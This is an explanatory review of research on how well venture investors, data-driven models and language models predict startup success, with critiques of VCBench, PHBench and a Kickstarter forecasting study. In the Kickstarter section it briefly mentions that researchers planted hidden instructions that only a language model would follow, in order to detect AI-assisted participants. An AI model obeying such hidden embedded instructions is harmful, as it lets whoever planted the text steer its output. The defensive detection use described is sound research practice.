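Funding is also a poor stand-in for returns, since a profitable company that never raises another round, like the invented Birch, would score zero. Knicker and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also caution that their results describe investors as a group and don't prove that any individual VC lacks skill.

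### Early luck and better deals

If some VCs keep succeeding, they may be better judges or they may see better startups. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) tried to separate the two explanations using 46,013 VC investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE Insight. If a VC firm had one more IPO among its first ten investments than another firm, its later investments were 1.6 percentage points more likely to go public. Fewer than one in five investments went public overall, so this is a relative increase of about 8%. Early success continued to predict later success for as many as 50 further investments.

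About half of this effect came from where, when and at what stage the firms invested. A firm that started out backing Californian software companies just before a boom did well, as did other investors in that market. To see whether the rest was judgement, Nanda and colleagues replaced each firm's own early record with the success of other VCs who had invested in the same places, industries and years. This measures how favourable the firm's surroundings were, regardless of how well it chose companies. It predicted the firm's later success as strongly as the firm's own early record did.

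When the successful firms moved into industries and regions that were new to them, they chose no better than firms with a poor start, which suggests they were not better at spotting promising industries. They did, however, join larger groups of investors and move from first rounds to later ones, when it is easier to see which companies will succeed. Allowing for these changes removed most of their remaining advantage.

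Nanda and colleagues conclude that early success, even if it was luck, brings VC firms better deals. Founders want a well-known investor and will accept a lower price to get one, and other VCs invite successful firms to invest with them. This doesn't happen on the stock market, where anybody can buy any share at the market price and fund managers' success rarely lasts.

Jackson and Strebulaev found more evidence for this explanation in the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's yearly ranking of 100 top VCs. They rebuilt the ranking from public data and compared VCs who narrowly made the list with VCs who narrowly missed it. Over the next few years, those on the list had about 10% more success with their investments, relative to the average. The companies they had already invested in did no better, so the list probably helped them get into better deals rather than making them better advisers.

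The comparison isn't quite a random experiment. The rebuilt ranking correctly predicted only about 60% of the American VCs on the list, and *Forbes* asks VCs and their firms directly about their investments, so some VCs who made the list unexpectedly may have had promising companies that the researchers couldn't see. But the two groups had similar results before the list came out, which makes this less likely.

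Better access is a weaker explanation for the study of 255 angels, since members of the platform could all see the same pitches.

### One firm's view of 8,815 startups

The best evidence of judgement comes from a VC firm that kept records of the startups it refused. Jang and Kaplan obtained the files of this Chicago firm, which invests in very young companies and saw 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021. The firm studied 366 of them in detail, scored them on team, market, product and prospects of being sold or raising more money, and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan followed the startups until March 2024. The table leaves out startups the firm refused because of their location.

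| By March 2024 | Refused without scoring | Scored, then refused | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | 5,041 | 244 | 114 |
| Raised at least $1 million from VCs | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Failed | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The firm did better than chance at both steps. The startups it scored went on to raise more money than those it dismissed, and the ones it funded raised more than those it scored but refused. The difference in failures between the funded startups and those it scored but refused is small enough to be luck.

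The firm's investment might have caused some of the startups' success. Jang and Kaplan think this effect was small, because the firm rarely took a board seat, its average first investment was about $110,000, and most of the startups it scored and rejected also raised VC money. But the firm expected to help its companies raise their next round, and the study measures success by later funding. The firm may also do well on this measure partly because it shares other VCs' tastes.

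Later funding was associated with higher returns for the firm, but not reliably. Among the 89 investments with results by the end of 2022, the 26 companies that had raised at least $10 million had a median multiple of 3, compared with 1 for the rest. But the best investment was a company that sold for almost 70 times what the firm had paid. It had raised less than $1 million, which is a failure to raise money by the study's measure. If the cheques were of equal size, that company brought in about a quarter of the total value.

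The firm's team score predicted whether a startup would raise $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million or more, or survive. Its product score predicted the $10 million and $25 million rounds. Startups that scored high on both product and market were over 28 percentage points more likely to raise $10 million, and a rule of picking them would have done better than the firm's own choices. Jang and Kaplan tested this rule on the same deals they found it in, so it still needs testing on new ones.

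These results only partly support Jang and Kaplan's view that VCs give the team too much weight. The team score differed more than any other between funded and refused startups, but once the researchers adjusted for year and industry, it no longer had a clear effect on the decision, while the product score did. The firm also named the team as its reason in less than 1% of refusals.

### Why scores look useless among funded startups

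*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) seems to show the opposite. It examines a successful VC firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade and whose partners scored each startup when they first invested. The scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with returns. Companies that returned more than three times the money invested had received much the same scores as those that lost money. For a sample of angel investors, the correlation between their recorded interest in each deal and its return was also below 0.1.

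A firm's scores can help it choose startups even if they barely predict returns among the startups it funds. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with returns across all the startups the firm sees, and it funds the top 1%. The funded startups will all have high scores, so their scores will vary little. If scores and returns both follow a bell curve, the correlation among the funded startups will be about 0.10. The low figure that Kerr and colleagues report is therefore compatible with a firm that screens fairly well.

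The two studies are consistent if VCs are better at rejecting weak startups than at ranking strong ones. The Nigerian judges also had trouble ranking strong startups, as did the MIT mentors among funded ventures. Ranking strong startups matters a great deal for returns. Kerr and colleagues estimate that 55% of American startups that first raised VC money between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money produced about half of the money investors got back.

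### What an investor can learn from their own deals

Even if some investors judge better than others, they may not have learned it by investing, because they get so little feedback. Suppose startups with experienced founders succeed 20% of the time and others 10%, and an angel backs ten of each over a decade. There is about a 62% chance that more of the experienced founders will succeed, a 21% chance of a tie, and a 16% chance that more of the others will succeed. So more than a third of angels would not see the experienced founders do better, even though experience doubles the chance of success in this example. Most useful clues are weaker than that.

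Shepherd, Zacharakis and Baron (2003), in *VCs' decision processes*, found that the gains from experience level off and that more experience may not always be better. Consistent with this, Jackson and Strebulaev found that VCs in their first ten years were 3.1 percentage points more likely to succeed with an investment than VCs with longer careers. That doesn't prove that judgement declines with age, because among VCs with the same number of past successes, those with shorter careers have succeeded more often per year and may be the better investors.

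In Norway, Karlsen and colleagues found that angels who invested more than once earned about 5% more than those who invested once. But the repeat angels' first investments had already produced slightly more big winners, and angels whose first investment did well were more likely to make a second, so some had become experienced because they had succeeded. The repeat angels' advantage in choosing companies also became uncertain once the researchers accounted for the angels' contacts and time on company boards.

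Board experience in general made no difference to angels' returns, but angels who had sat on the board of a company in the same industry as the startup earned about 6.7% more. Angels seemed to learn the most from startup boards and nothing useful from public company boards.

These angels seem to have chosen better companies rather than improved the ones they backed. Their companies had higher revenue than others, but revenue didn't clearly rise after they joined, and they earned no more than other investors in the same company. Karlsen and colleagues couldn't see the deals that angels refused, so it's also possible that good founders sought out investors who knew their industry. Either way, the useful experience came from running companies in the field, which gives quicker and clearer feedback than waiting for a return on shares.

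Experience can also change what investors look for without making them more accurate. *VC investors' venture screening* (Moritz, 2022) found that very experienced investors cared especially about the management team's track record. If the team matters as little for large successes elsewhere as it did at the Chicago firm, experience may strengthen a preference that doesn't help.

### Does gut feel find the big winners?

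Experienced angels often say they decide by gut feel. Huang (2018), in *The Role of Investor Gut Feel in Managing Complexity and Extreme Risk*, argues that gut feel, unlike a snap impulse, combines emotion with deliberate thought and draws on knowledge of startups that the investor has built up over years. If so, gut feel could contain the valid private knowledge that the lens model calls C.

In *Managing the Unknowable*, Huang and Pearce (2015) examined how well angels' criteria work, using a field experiment and a study that followed investments over time. According to a magazine-style account of the research, *Is 'Gut Feel' a Good Reason to Invest in a Startup?* (2018), decisions that angels attributed to gut feel led to fewer successes, but the companies that succeeded performed much better. An angel would want this pattern if a few huge winners produce most of the returns.

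The pattern is also compatible with losing money. Three invented angels each make 50 investments of equal size, and their failures return nothing.

| | Successes | Average multiple of the successes | Money returned per €1 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious angel | 10 | 6 | €1.20 |
| First gut-feel angel | 4 | 10 | €0.80 |
| Second gut-feel angel | 4 | 25 | €2.00 |

Both gut-feel angels have fewer but better successes than the cautious one, yet one loses a fifth of the money and the other doubles it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare the total each angel invested, including in failures, with the total each got back, rather than look only at the average performance of the successes.

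Even a high total return can depend on one company. If the second angel's four successes returned 70, 10, 10 and 10 times the money, the portfolio without the best one would have returned only about €0.60 per €1. A researcher would need to study many angels and many different startups to show that investors using gut feel pick such companies more often than chance.

Angels may rely on gut feel mostly when a company is too new or too strange to analyse. Such companies probably fail more often and occasionally grow much larger. If so, random picks among them would show the same pattern. A fair test would compare the angels' choices with other startups that were equally hard to analyse.

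It also matters whether an angel attributes a decision to gut feel when making it or only after seeing the result. Huang sat in on pitch and board meetings to check whether investors' explanations matched what they did, which should catch some explanations that changed later.

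## Can a model find the few startups that produce most of the returns?

A single company can decide whether a portfolio makes a profit, whether an angel investor picks the startups by gut feel or a model picks them. Avoiding failures is a different task from finding rare winners, so a model can be good at the first and still cost its user money if it steers them away from the startup that would have returned thirty times the investment.

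### Thirty investments and one winner

A hypothetical fund invests one unit of money in each of 30 startups. Twenty return nothing, nine return double the money, and one returns 30 times the money. The fund gets back 48 units, or 1.6 times its investment, and 30 of them come from one company. A model then helps the fund replace five of the failures with startups that return double.

| Portfolio | Return nothing | Return double | Return thirty times | Fund's multiple |
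|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 20 | 9 | 1 | 1.60 |
| With the model, winner kept | 15 | 14 | 1 | 1.93 |
| With the model, winner lost | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the model also halves the fund's chance of holding the winner, and the fund holds a startup that returns twice the investment when it misses the winner, the fund is equally likely to return 1.93 or 1.00 times its money. The expected multiple is 1.47, lower than before.

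The fund gains two units by avoiding a failure and loses 28 by missing the winner, so it has to avoid 14 failures to make up for each winner it misses. If it avoids only five, it does worse on average when its chance of holding the winner is below about 64%.

Counting successes hides this loss. The model raises the number of startups that return more than they cost from 10 of 30 to 15 of 30, whether or not the winner is among them. A researcher would report that precision had risen from 33% to 50%. The fund's managers might not notice the loss either, because half the time they would still hold the winner and do better than before.

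*Venture Selection Via Machine Learning* (Bissoto, 2024) expresses the trade-off as a product. If a startup returns R times the money with probability p, and otherwise returns nothing, the expected multiple is p × R. Raising p from 7% to 8% increases the expected multiple only if R falls by less than an eighth. In the invented fund, p rises from a third to a half, but the average success returns 2.9 times the money instead of 4.8, so the expected multiple falls.

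### VC firms that hired data scientists

In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) found that VC firms that adopted machine learning and similar tools became better at avoiding failures but less likely to back the rare startups that became major successes. The paper's 2025 revision keeps both findings.

Firms seldom announce when they start using such tools, so researchers infer the date from the firms' employees. Crumling (2024), in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, follows Bonelli's approach and dates adoption from a firm's first data hire. A hire shows that a firm was building tools, but not how much weight the partners gave the scores.

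Bonelli also measured how familiar each startup's business was by comparing its description with those of earlier VC-funded startups in the same industry. In a 2025 HEC Paris interview, *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, he explains that adopters moved towards familiar businesses. Among these, they got better at picking startups that would survive and raise more money, but they became less likely to fund startups that went public or obtained highly cited patents.

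Adopters differ from other VC firms in many ways. The 59 that Crumling identified managed $1.3 billion on average, against $0.4 billion for the rest, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the tools with the effect of size. Bonelli instead used the launch of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. The service made software and web companies cheaper to start, so VCs investing in those industries suddenly had more startups to evaluate and more reason to automate. The changes in their investments suggest that the tools caused the shift.

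That argument works only if cloud computing affected these VCs' results through their tools alone, but it may also have changed the startups themselves. If cheap computing drew in many more speculative companies, the share that went public could have fallen whatever tools the VCs used. Such an influx less easily explains why failures also fell among the familiar companies, so Bonelli's explanation is more plausible.

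Fewer flotations don't necessarily mean lower returns, because the effect depends on how many winners the adopters gave up and how large those were. By contrast, *Data-Driven Venture Capital (DDVC)* (2021), a talk that compared matched portfolios, reported that data-driven firms tended to have more successful exits, though that count ignores the size of the exits.

### Why past data favours familiar companies

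A model forecasts a startup's future from what happened to similar companies. Suppose its training data include 300 companies that sell accounting software, half of which survived, and two that make batteries from a new material, both of which failed. The model gives a new accounting software company a 50% chance of survival. It must base its forecast for a new battery company on those two failures or on a broader group, such as all manufacturers, of which perhaps 30% survived. Either way, the battery company ranks lower, and the forecast doesn't reflect whether its battery works. The French model's preference for conventional businesses fits this pattern.

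Difficulty judging unusual startups does little harm to a model's measured accuracy, since most startups resemble earlier ones. It matters to an investor if the largest successes tend to come from companies with few precedents. In *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, Mazet Sonilhac asks whether founders might respond by proposing more conventional businesses, but nobody has yet measured this.

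### Searching where other investors don't look

Data tools can also help a VC firm find startups it would never have heard of through its contacts, which might lead it to more unusual companies. Crumling studied this in 62,020 investments by 927 American VC firms between 2010 and 2022. After adopting data tools, firms made about 15% more investments a year outside the main hubs of San Francisco, San Jose, New York and Boston. Firms that hired a venture partner, who also looks for deals, expanded mainly within the hubs.

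Overall, Crumling found no clear change in the chance that an adopter's startup would go public or become a unicorn, a private company valued at over $1 billion. But outside the hubs, adopters' startups were 2.6 percentage points more likely to do so, a relative increase of 26%. In places with 25 or fewer VC investments in the previous five years, the gain was 4.5 points, but the startups were less likely to raise another round.

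This pattern of more failures and more big successes is the reverse of what Bonelli found. The results may differ because the two studies capture different uses of the tools. A model that screens a list can only remove startups, while a search program adds them.

The result for the quietest places probably depends on a handful of companies, because adopters made only 2,964 of the investments and this test covers only first investments up to 2018, few of which were in such places. A later summary, ECGI's *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, reports that adopters' investments outside their usual regions and industries did especially well "conditional on surviving early funding rounds". Counting only survivors can make a risky group look better than it is. If 60 of 100 startups survive and 12 become major successes, the success rate among survivors is 20%.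 If only 40 survive and 10 become major successes, the rate is 25%, even though fewer startups succeeded.

### What should the model learn to predict?

Researchers could train a model on winners alone, but there are few of them. Bissoto's data cover 34,902 American funding rounds between 1995 and 2015. Of these, 53% were followed by another round, 38% were in startups that were later acquired, and only 7% were in startups that went public. That 7% represents an even smaller number of companies, because a startup that goes public has usually raised several rounds.

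Startups that go public are common compared with the few that produce most of a fund's returns. If one startup in 1,000 returns a hundred times the money invested, a database of 30,000 contains 30 such winners. Suppose half of all founders have a trait that doubles the chance of a huge success. On average, 20 of the 30 winners will have the trait, compared with 15 if it made no difference. But an equally common trait with no effect would still turn up in 20 or more of the 30 about 5% of the time. If a researcher tests 100 such traits, about five will look at least as predictive as the real one typically does.

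Survival is much easier for a model to learn to predict. With 30,000 startups, a trait that raises the survival rate from 50% to 52% would be easy to tell from chance. This is a good practical reason to choose a common outcome, as Blohm and colleagues did. But the traits that help a company survive may differ from those that make it huge. Judging by the Chicago firm's scores in Jang and Kaplan's study, a model trained to predict a first $1 million of funding would favour strong teams, and one trained to predict larger rounds would favour strong products.

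Researchers can also train a model to predict the size of the result instead of a yes or no, which uses information from every company. However, extreme results then distort the model. Many methods minimise squared errors, so failing to foresee a company that returns 70 times the money invested counts as much as 4,900 errors of one times the money. The model will therefore favour that company's traits, including those unrelated to its success.

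Taking logarithms prevents this, but it also gives the largest companies less weight. On a log scale, the gap between revenue of €10,000 and €1 million is the same as the gap between €1 million and €100 million. A model can then score well by separating tiny companies from small ones, which is of little use to an investor looking for the €100 million companies. A yes-or-no target, such as whether a company is in the top 5% by revenue, avoids this problem. Lyonnet and Stern also tried that target.

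### Models that found big successes

Bissoto disputes the idea that models must give up winners to avoid failures. He trained random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees built on different random samples of the data, to predict which startups would go public. He compared their picks with those of an imaginary investor who chose startups at random, and only as many as succeeded.

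The model put 55% more money into startups that went public and about half as much into failures. In the Series A and B rounds, its picks were almost four times as likely to go public as the random investor's. About 7% of startups raising a Series A eventually went public, so roughly a quarter of the model's Series A picks did.

As a stand-in for high returns, he also checked whether a startup later raised at least ten times all the money it had raised before. In pre-seed rounds, the smallest and earliest, 55% of the model's picks did so, compared with 41% of random ones. An investor could therefore cut failures without losing the startups that grew fastest, at least as measured by fundraising.

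Some of that accuracy may come from leakage. A model that used only features of startups' names raised the success rate of picks at Series D, a late stage, from 18% to 26%. A name may legitimately reveal a startup's industry, but databases usually list companies under their current names, and successful companies sometimes change their names as they grow. Bissoto also retrained the model on only the previous five years or one year of data, and the model kept most of its lead. Flotations usually come years after an early round, so this retraining protects against leakage only if the training data also excludes outcomes after the decision date.

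Bissoto argues that Bonelli's finding reflects how VCs use models rather than the limits of the models. As evidence, he looks at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which released free machine-learning software in 2015 and 2016. Before 2016, the three companies took part in 1.2% of the funding rounds of startups that later went public, and afterwards in about 6.25%. But their share would also have risen if they had invested in more startups of every kind, or if good startups had wanted a famous technology company as a shareholder.

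Other evidence suggests that models can identify the most successful companies. The French model's picks had far higher revenue than the VCs' picks, although fewer of them were acquired or went public. Some language models have also done well on VCBench, which counts founders as successes only if their outcomes exceeded $500 million.

### One champion or a majority

*Catching outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) found that the investment committees of major VC firms often let one enthusiastic partner, a champion, approve an early-stage deal even if the others are less keen. The firms say they do this to "catch outliers". For later-stage deals, the same firms require a majority or, according to the 2020 version of the study, sometimes unanimity.

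In the researchers' mathematical model, each partner sees a different aspect of a startup. The table gives marks out of 10 for two invented startups from five partners, each judging one subject.

| Partner's subject | Heron | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10 | 7 |
| Market | 4 | 7 |
| Team | 5 | 6 |
| Finances | 3 | 7 |
| Competition | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 5.4 | 6.6 |

If each partner votes for every startup they mark 6 or higher, Finch gets all five votes and Heron gets one. If a single mark of 9 or higher is enough to fund a startup, the firm funds Heron and refuses Finch.

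Whether a majority vote or a single champion is the better rule depends on where great value comes from. If two strangers' heights add up to 4.1 metres, both are probably tall, but if their fortunes add up to €1 billion, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. If startups' strengths behave like heights, the best startups are good at most things and a majority of partners will recognise them. If they behave like fortunes, a great startup may owe its value to one extraordinary strength, and only the partner who understands that strength may recognise the startup's value. Malenko and colleagues show that a champion is the better rule when the distribution of values has a heavy enough tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough to matter a great deal. They consider the tail heavy enough in early-stage deals but not in later ones.

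The earlier advice to average the partners' independent scores therefore has a limit. Averaging cancels errors when the partners all judge the same thing, but when they judge different things, it lets four ordinary marks obscure Heron's 10. A model that adds up weighted facts has the same weakness. Decision trees can learn that one exceptional strength is enough, but only if the training data contain enough winners of that kind.

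The champion rule also lets more mistakes through. If each of five partners wrongly wants to fund 3% of weak startups, independently of the others, about 14% of weak startups will have at least one champion. A partner who is overconfident or easily charmed by a lively pitch would make this worse. Showing that the rule works would require a comparison of returns, because firms' voting habits and a mathematical model can only show why it might make sense.

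A champion can help a startup only if it reaches the partners. According to Saïd Business School's *Algorithms are deciding which startups get seen by venture capitalists*, which draws on interviews and case studies, VC firms increasingly use AI to filter deals before any person reviews them, and fewer startups get a partner's direct attention. A filter that favours companies resembling past successes could remove Heron before the partners had a chance to vote on it.

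## Do language models judge startups better than investors?

A model trained on a table of past startups can use only the facts in the table, so it has little relevant information about a company that makes batteries from a new material. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which also gives it a great deal of information about chemistry, markets and business. An investor can give it a pitch and ask for a verdict without first training it on any startups. Its response can draw on the pitch's description of how the battery works, compare the battery with rival products and mention that the founders have never run a factory.

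Experts get some of the valid knowledge described in the lens model from reading, so a language model might have that knowledge too. But it can't call a founder's former employer, and the text it learned from contains fashions and stereotypes about founders as well as facts.

### When the model recognises the company

Researchers usually test a model on startups whose outcomes they already know. This test can fail with a language model, because its training text may describe what happened to those startups. If a researcher asks a model trained in 2024 whether a home-sharing website founded in 2008 will succeed, the answer will mostly reflect what the model memorized in training.

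Removing a founder's name from a profile isn't enough to stop a language model from identifying them. During the development of *VCBench*, a test that asks models to pick successful founders, OpenAI's o3 model used web search to name an anonymous founder in under two minutes. The profile mentioned a senior job at a genomics company worth over $3 billion and an earlier one at a startup sold for over $150 million.

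The researchers then removed the names of companies and places, replaced each university with its world ranking and each job's start and end dates with a rough duration, and sorted the industries into 61 groups. To check the result, they asked models to identify 300 successful founders. A model with web search named 77% of them from the original profiles and 15% from the final ones. A model without web search named 17% and 1.3%, respectively.

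Language models seem to score much higher when they can recognize the founder. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged profiles that lacked only the founder's name, 46% of its picks were successes, compared with 29% on the anonymous version. The model o3 found 21% of all successes using the fuller profiles and 7% using the anonymous ones. The fuller profiles also contain more useful facts, such as which company a founder worked for, but the researchers suspect that recognition explains most of the gain.

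Another precaution is to use an old model. *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025), which predicts startups' success with a language model and a network of related companies, reports its main results with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models scored higher, but their training data might have included information about the test companies. Using an old model reduces that risk, but the results are weak evidence of how well current models perform.

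Even a model that doesn't recognise any of the founders has some hindsight. Its training data covers the 2010s, so it includes information about which industries produced huge companies that an investor in 2012 didn't have. The cleanest test is to have the model predict results that don't exist yet.

### Thirty live projects

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, by Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde, tested how well 19 language models and two groups of people could forecast which of 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter would raise the most money. Each project had a goal of at least $10,000 and had launched after every model's training data ended. The models and people made their forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money. The researchers put the forecasts in a public archive before they knew the results.

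Each model compared all 30 projects in pairs, judging each pair in both orders in case it favoured whichever project it read first. That made 870 comparisons. In each one, the model wrote an analysis of about 300 words and named a winner. The researchers then ranked the projects by number of wins.

The first group of people were 346 American managers, recruited online, who had experience evaluating business options. Each made three comparisons, and together they covered all 870. The researchers excluded anyone who pasted in an answer or typed implausibly fast, and they hid instructions in the text that only a language model would follow. The second group were three students or recent graduates of a leading business school who had worked in fields such as investment banking, consulting or venture capital. The study calls them investors, but they weren't necessarily experienced at choosing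 startups. They ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed.

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a forecast put the projects in exactly the right order.

| Who made the forecast | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 | not given |
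| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| The 346 managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

Even with small, weak models included, the average model did slightly better than the best person. (The study gives the best investor's share of correct pairs as about 60%, but 67% fits a correlation of 0.45 better.) With only 30 projects, the margins of error are wide. Luck can't easily explain the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the managers, but a gap as large as the one between Gemini and the best investor would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also tends to overstate how good that model is. However, the larger GPT-5 models all scored between 0.67 and 0.71, and mostly the same models did well, though with lower scores, when the researchers repeated the test on 26 new projects without human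 participants.

The managers probably scored low partly because they shared some mistaken ideas about what would sell. Each project received about 70 verdicts, enough to cancel much of the random error.

The eight projects that raised the most were all physical products, and many of the apps raised less than $1,000. A rule that ranked the 13 physical products above the 17 apps, websites and software projects would have had a rank correlation of about 0.63, well above the best investor's. The rule benefits from hindsight, but someone who knew crowdfunding might have guessed it. The models may have done better largely because they had more information about what people buy on such sites. Their instructions, unlike the managers', also cast them as expert crowdfunding analysts.

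### Two projects with most of the money

The managers did much better on a measure of how well forecasters picked the projects that raised the most money. It divides the total raised by a forecaster's top five picks by the total raised by the actual top five. Random picks would score 19% on average. The managers scored 85% and the best investor 50%. Eleven of the models also scored above 83%, and no other forecaster scored more than about 50%.

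The scores split this way because two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised $911,000 between them, 69% of all the money. Any top five that included both scored at least 78%, and any that missed one scored at most 66%. The score therefore depends mostly on whether both products were picked. This shows how much a few winners matter, but it is weak evidence about who can find them.

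Combining forecasts seldom helped. Averaging Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, and averaging the three best models' rankings gave 0.69, both below Gemini alone. Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini gave 0.77, but the gain over Gemini alone is small enough to be luck. Anthropic's Claude models did well on general tests but came near the bottom of the models here, and a small version of Google's Gemma beat a larger one. Averaging several good models may still be safer for an investor, who has to choose before knowing which model will do best.

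### What a Kickstarter total has in common with a return

The task resembles an investor's first screening in some ways, because forecasters had only short descriptions and a few projects received most of the money.

The differences are larger. Kickstarter's backers mostly order a product, while an investor buys a share of a company at a negotiated price. A campaign ends within weeks, and a project that raises $400,000 may still lose money on every unit it ships. Companies that sell to other businesses rarely use the site. Knowing what appeals to consumers therefore matters much more on Kickstarter than in typical angel investing.

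Also, no investor had screened the projects. Six of the 30 raised less than $100, so a forecaster could gain a lot by spotting the weakest ones. The Nigerian judges and the Chicago VC firm had more trouble ranking strong candidates than rejecting weak ones, and this test doesn't show whether the same is true of language models.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* also cites a 2024 study by Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, in which language models' ratings of startup pitches had a correlation of 0.52 with VCs' ratings. That is a fair amount of agreement, but the models and the VCs could both be wrong about the same startups.

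### Nine thousand anonymous founders

*VCBench* comes closer to an investor's goal because it counts only very large successes. It contains 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. It counts 810 of them as successful because their company sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised more than that. The models received each founder's industry, education, jobs and sales of earlier companies, all from before the company started, but no information about the product.

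The table shows six of the nine models that judged every founder. The last column converts the results to the real world, where about 1.9% of founders succeed instead of 9%.

| Model | Founders picked, of 9,000 | Precision | Recall | Precision if 1.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 42 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | about 65 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 19% |
| o3 | about 135 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 13% |
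| GPT-4o | about 450 | 29.1% | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 2,800 | 17.2% | 59.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 4,400 | 12.6% | 69.1% | 2.7% |

GPT-4o ranked first on the F0.5 score. It picked about 131 of the 810 successes (16.2%) and about 320 of the 8,190 failures (3.9%). If it judged 100,000 founders, of whom 1,900 will succeed, it would pick about 308 successes and 3,830 failures at the same rates. Its precision, the share of its picks that succeed, would be 308 / 4,138, or 7.4%.

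For comparison, VCBench reports that 5.6% of the startups backed by leading VC firms reached this level of success, as did 3.2% of those backed by Y Combinator, a well-known accelerator. GPT-4o and five of the other eight models would do better than both. The other three would do worse than the leading firms because they picked so many founders.

### Is 7.4% really better than 5.6%?

The VCs' 5.6% comes from companies they backed, not from judging these 9,000 founders. To invest in a company, they had to hear about it, agree on a price and persuade it to take their money. They also help the companies they back to grow and raise more money, which increases their figure.

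The benchmark's definitions also inflate the models' figures. A founder counts as a failure if the company initially raised between $100,000 and $4 million, then wasn't sold, didn't go public and raised no substantial further funding within eight years. That seems to leave out the companies in between, such as one that sold for $100 million. Real investors also meet those founders, and a model would probably pick them more often than complete failures. Each such pick would count as a miss, so GPT-4o's true precision is probably below 7.4%.

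The most precise models also made few picks. DeepSeek-V3 chose about 42 founders, of whom 24 succeeded, and in one of the six batches it chose nobody. A VC fund that makes 30 investments might be happy with a model this selective. But if a model without web search can still recognise about 1% of the successful founders, or around 10 people, they could account for a substantial share of the 24 successes.

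The benchmark's creators aren't entirely disinterested. Two of them, Rick Chen and Ben Griffin of the University of Oxford, also worked on a second benchmark whose data requests go to an address at Vela Partners, a VC firm. The team has released half of the first benchmark's founder profiles so that others can test models on them, and kept the rest private to stop future models from learning the answers.

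### Numbers without words

The second benchmark, *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026), covers 67,292 launches from 2019 to 2025 on Product Hunt, a website where people vote on new products. Only 528 of the launches (0.78%) led to a Series A within 18 months. Three Gemini models were given 11 rounded facts about each launch, such as the votes, the number of makers and the day of the week, but not the product's name or what it did.

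The researchers compared the language models with models trained on 61 features of other launches from the same years. The test group had 6,753 launches, of which 53 led to a Series A. The comparison looked at each model's 50 highest-ranked launches. On average, 50 launches chosen at random would include fewer than one that led to a Series A.

| Model | Series A rounds among its top 50 |
|---|---|
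| Best combination of trained models | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 |
| Simple trained formula (logistic regression) | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |

The difference between 6 and 5 is too small to be meaningful, but further down the list the Gemini models fell clearly behind the simple formula. The winning combination's result is inflated because the researchers chose it from 144 attempts using these same launches. On a fresh set of launches, it found 5 in its top 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the three language models, found the fewest.

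Ihlamur and colleagues suggest that language models need names, descriptions and careers to judge startups well. That is plausible, since a trained model can learn from the data how much weight to give 200 votes, while a language model has to guess. But the two benchmarks test predictions of different outcomes, and the researchers tried only one set of instructions, so the comparison is only rough.

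### Predicting the sharks

Katcharovski had language models grade 600 pitches from *Shark Tank* on the eight-factor checklist, then trained other models to predict from those grades whether the investors would offer a deal. This could make the checklist much faster and cheaper to use, since a full assessment by experts can take up to six weeks and cost $1,400.

The best model was right about 85% of pitches. Forecasting a deal every time would be right about 66% of the time, the share of all the pitches that ended in a deal. The model used only three of the eight factors, along with the total grade and the money and shares on offer. A version with all eight factors was right 75% of the time. Katcharovski tried many combinations on a test set of 60 to 120 pitches, so luck probably explains part of the 85%.

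Grading against the checklist also improved GPT-4's own forecasts. On 31 pitches, it was right 18 times without the checklist, as often as if it had forecast a deal every time. With the checklist, it was right 24 times. Its score without the checklist suggests that it wasn't simply remembering the episodes, although they had aired on national television.

The model's grades had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the average grades of three trained students, while pairs of students correlated at only 0.47 with each other. This doesn't show that the model is a better judge than the students, because an average of three people's grades contains less noise than one person's, so any sensible grader will agree with it more closely. If the students' errors were independent, a perfect grader's expected correlation with the average would be about 0.85.

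These are all forecasts of what the investors on the show did. A model that predicted their decisions perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes, just as a model trained on funding decisions reproduces VCs' preferences.

### Startups that investors had already noticed

Two tests use companies from real investors' files. In *DIALECTIC*, several agents built on GPT-5 Mini collect facts about a startup, write arguments for and against investing, criticise them, and keep the strongest. The test covered 259 European startups that five VC funds had put on their watchlists in 2021. About a quarter went on to raise a Series A or later round.

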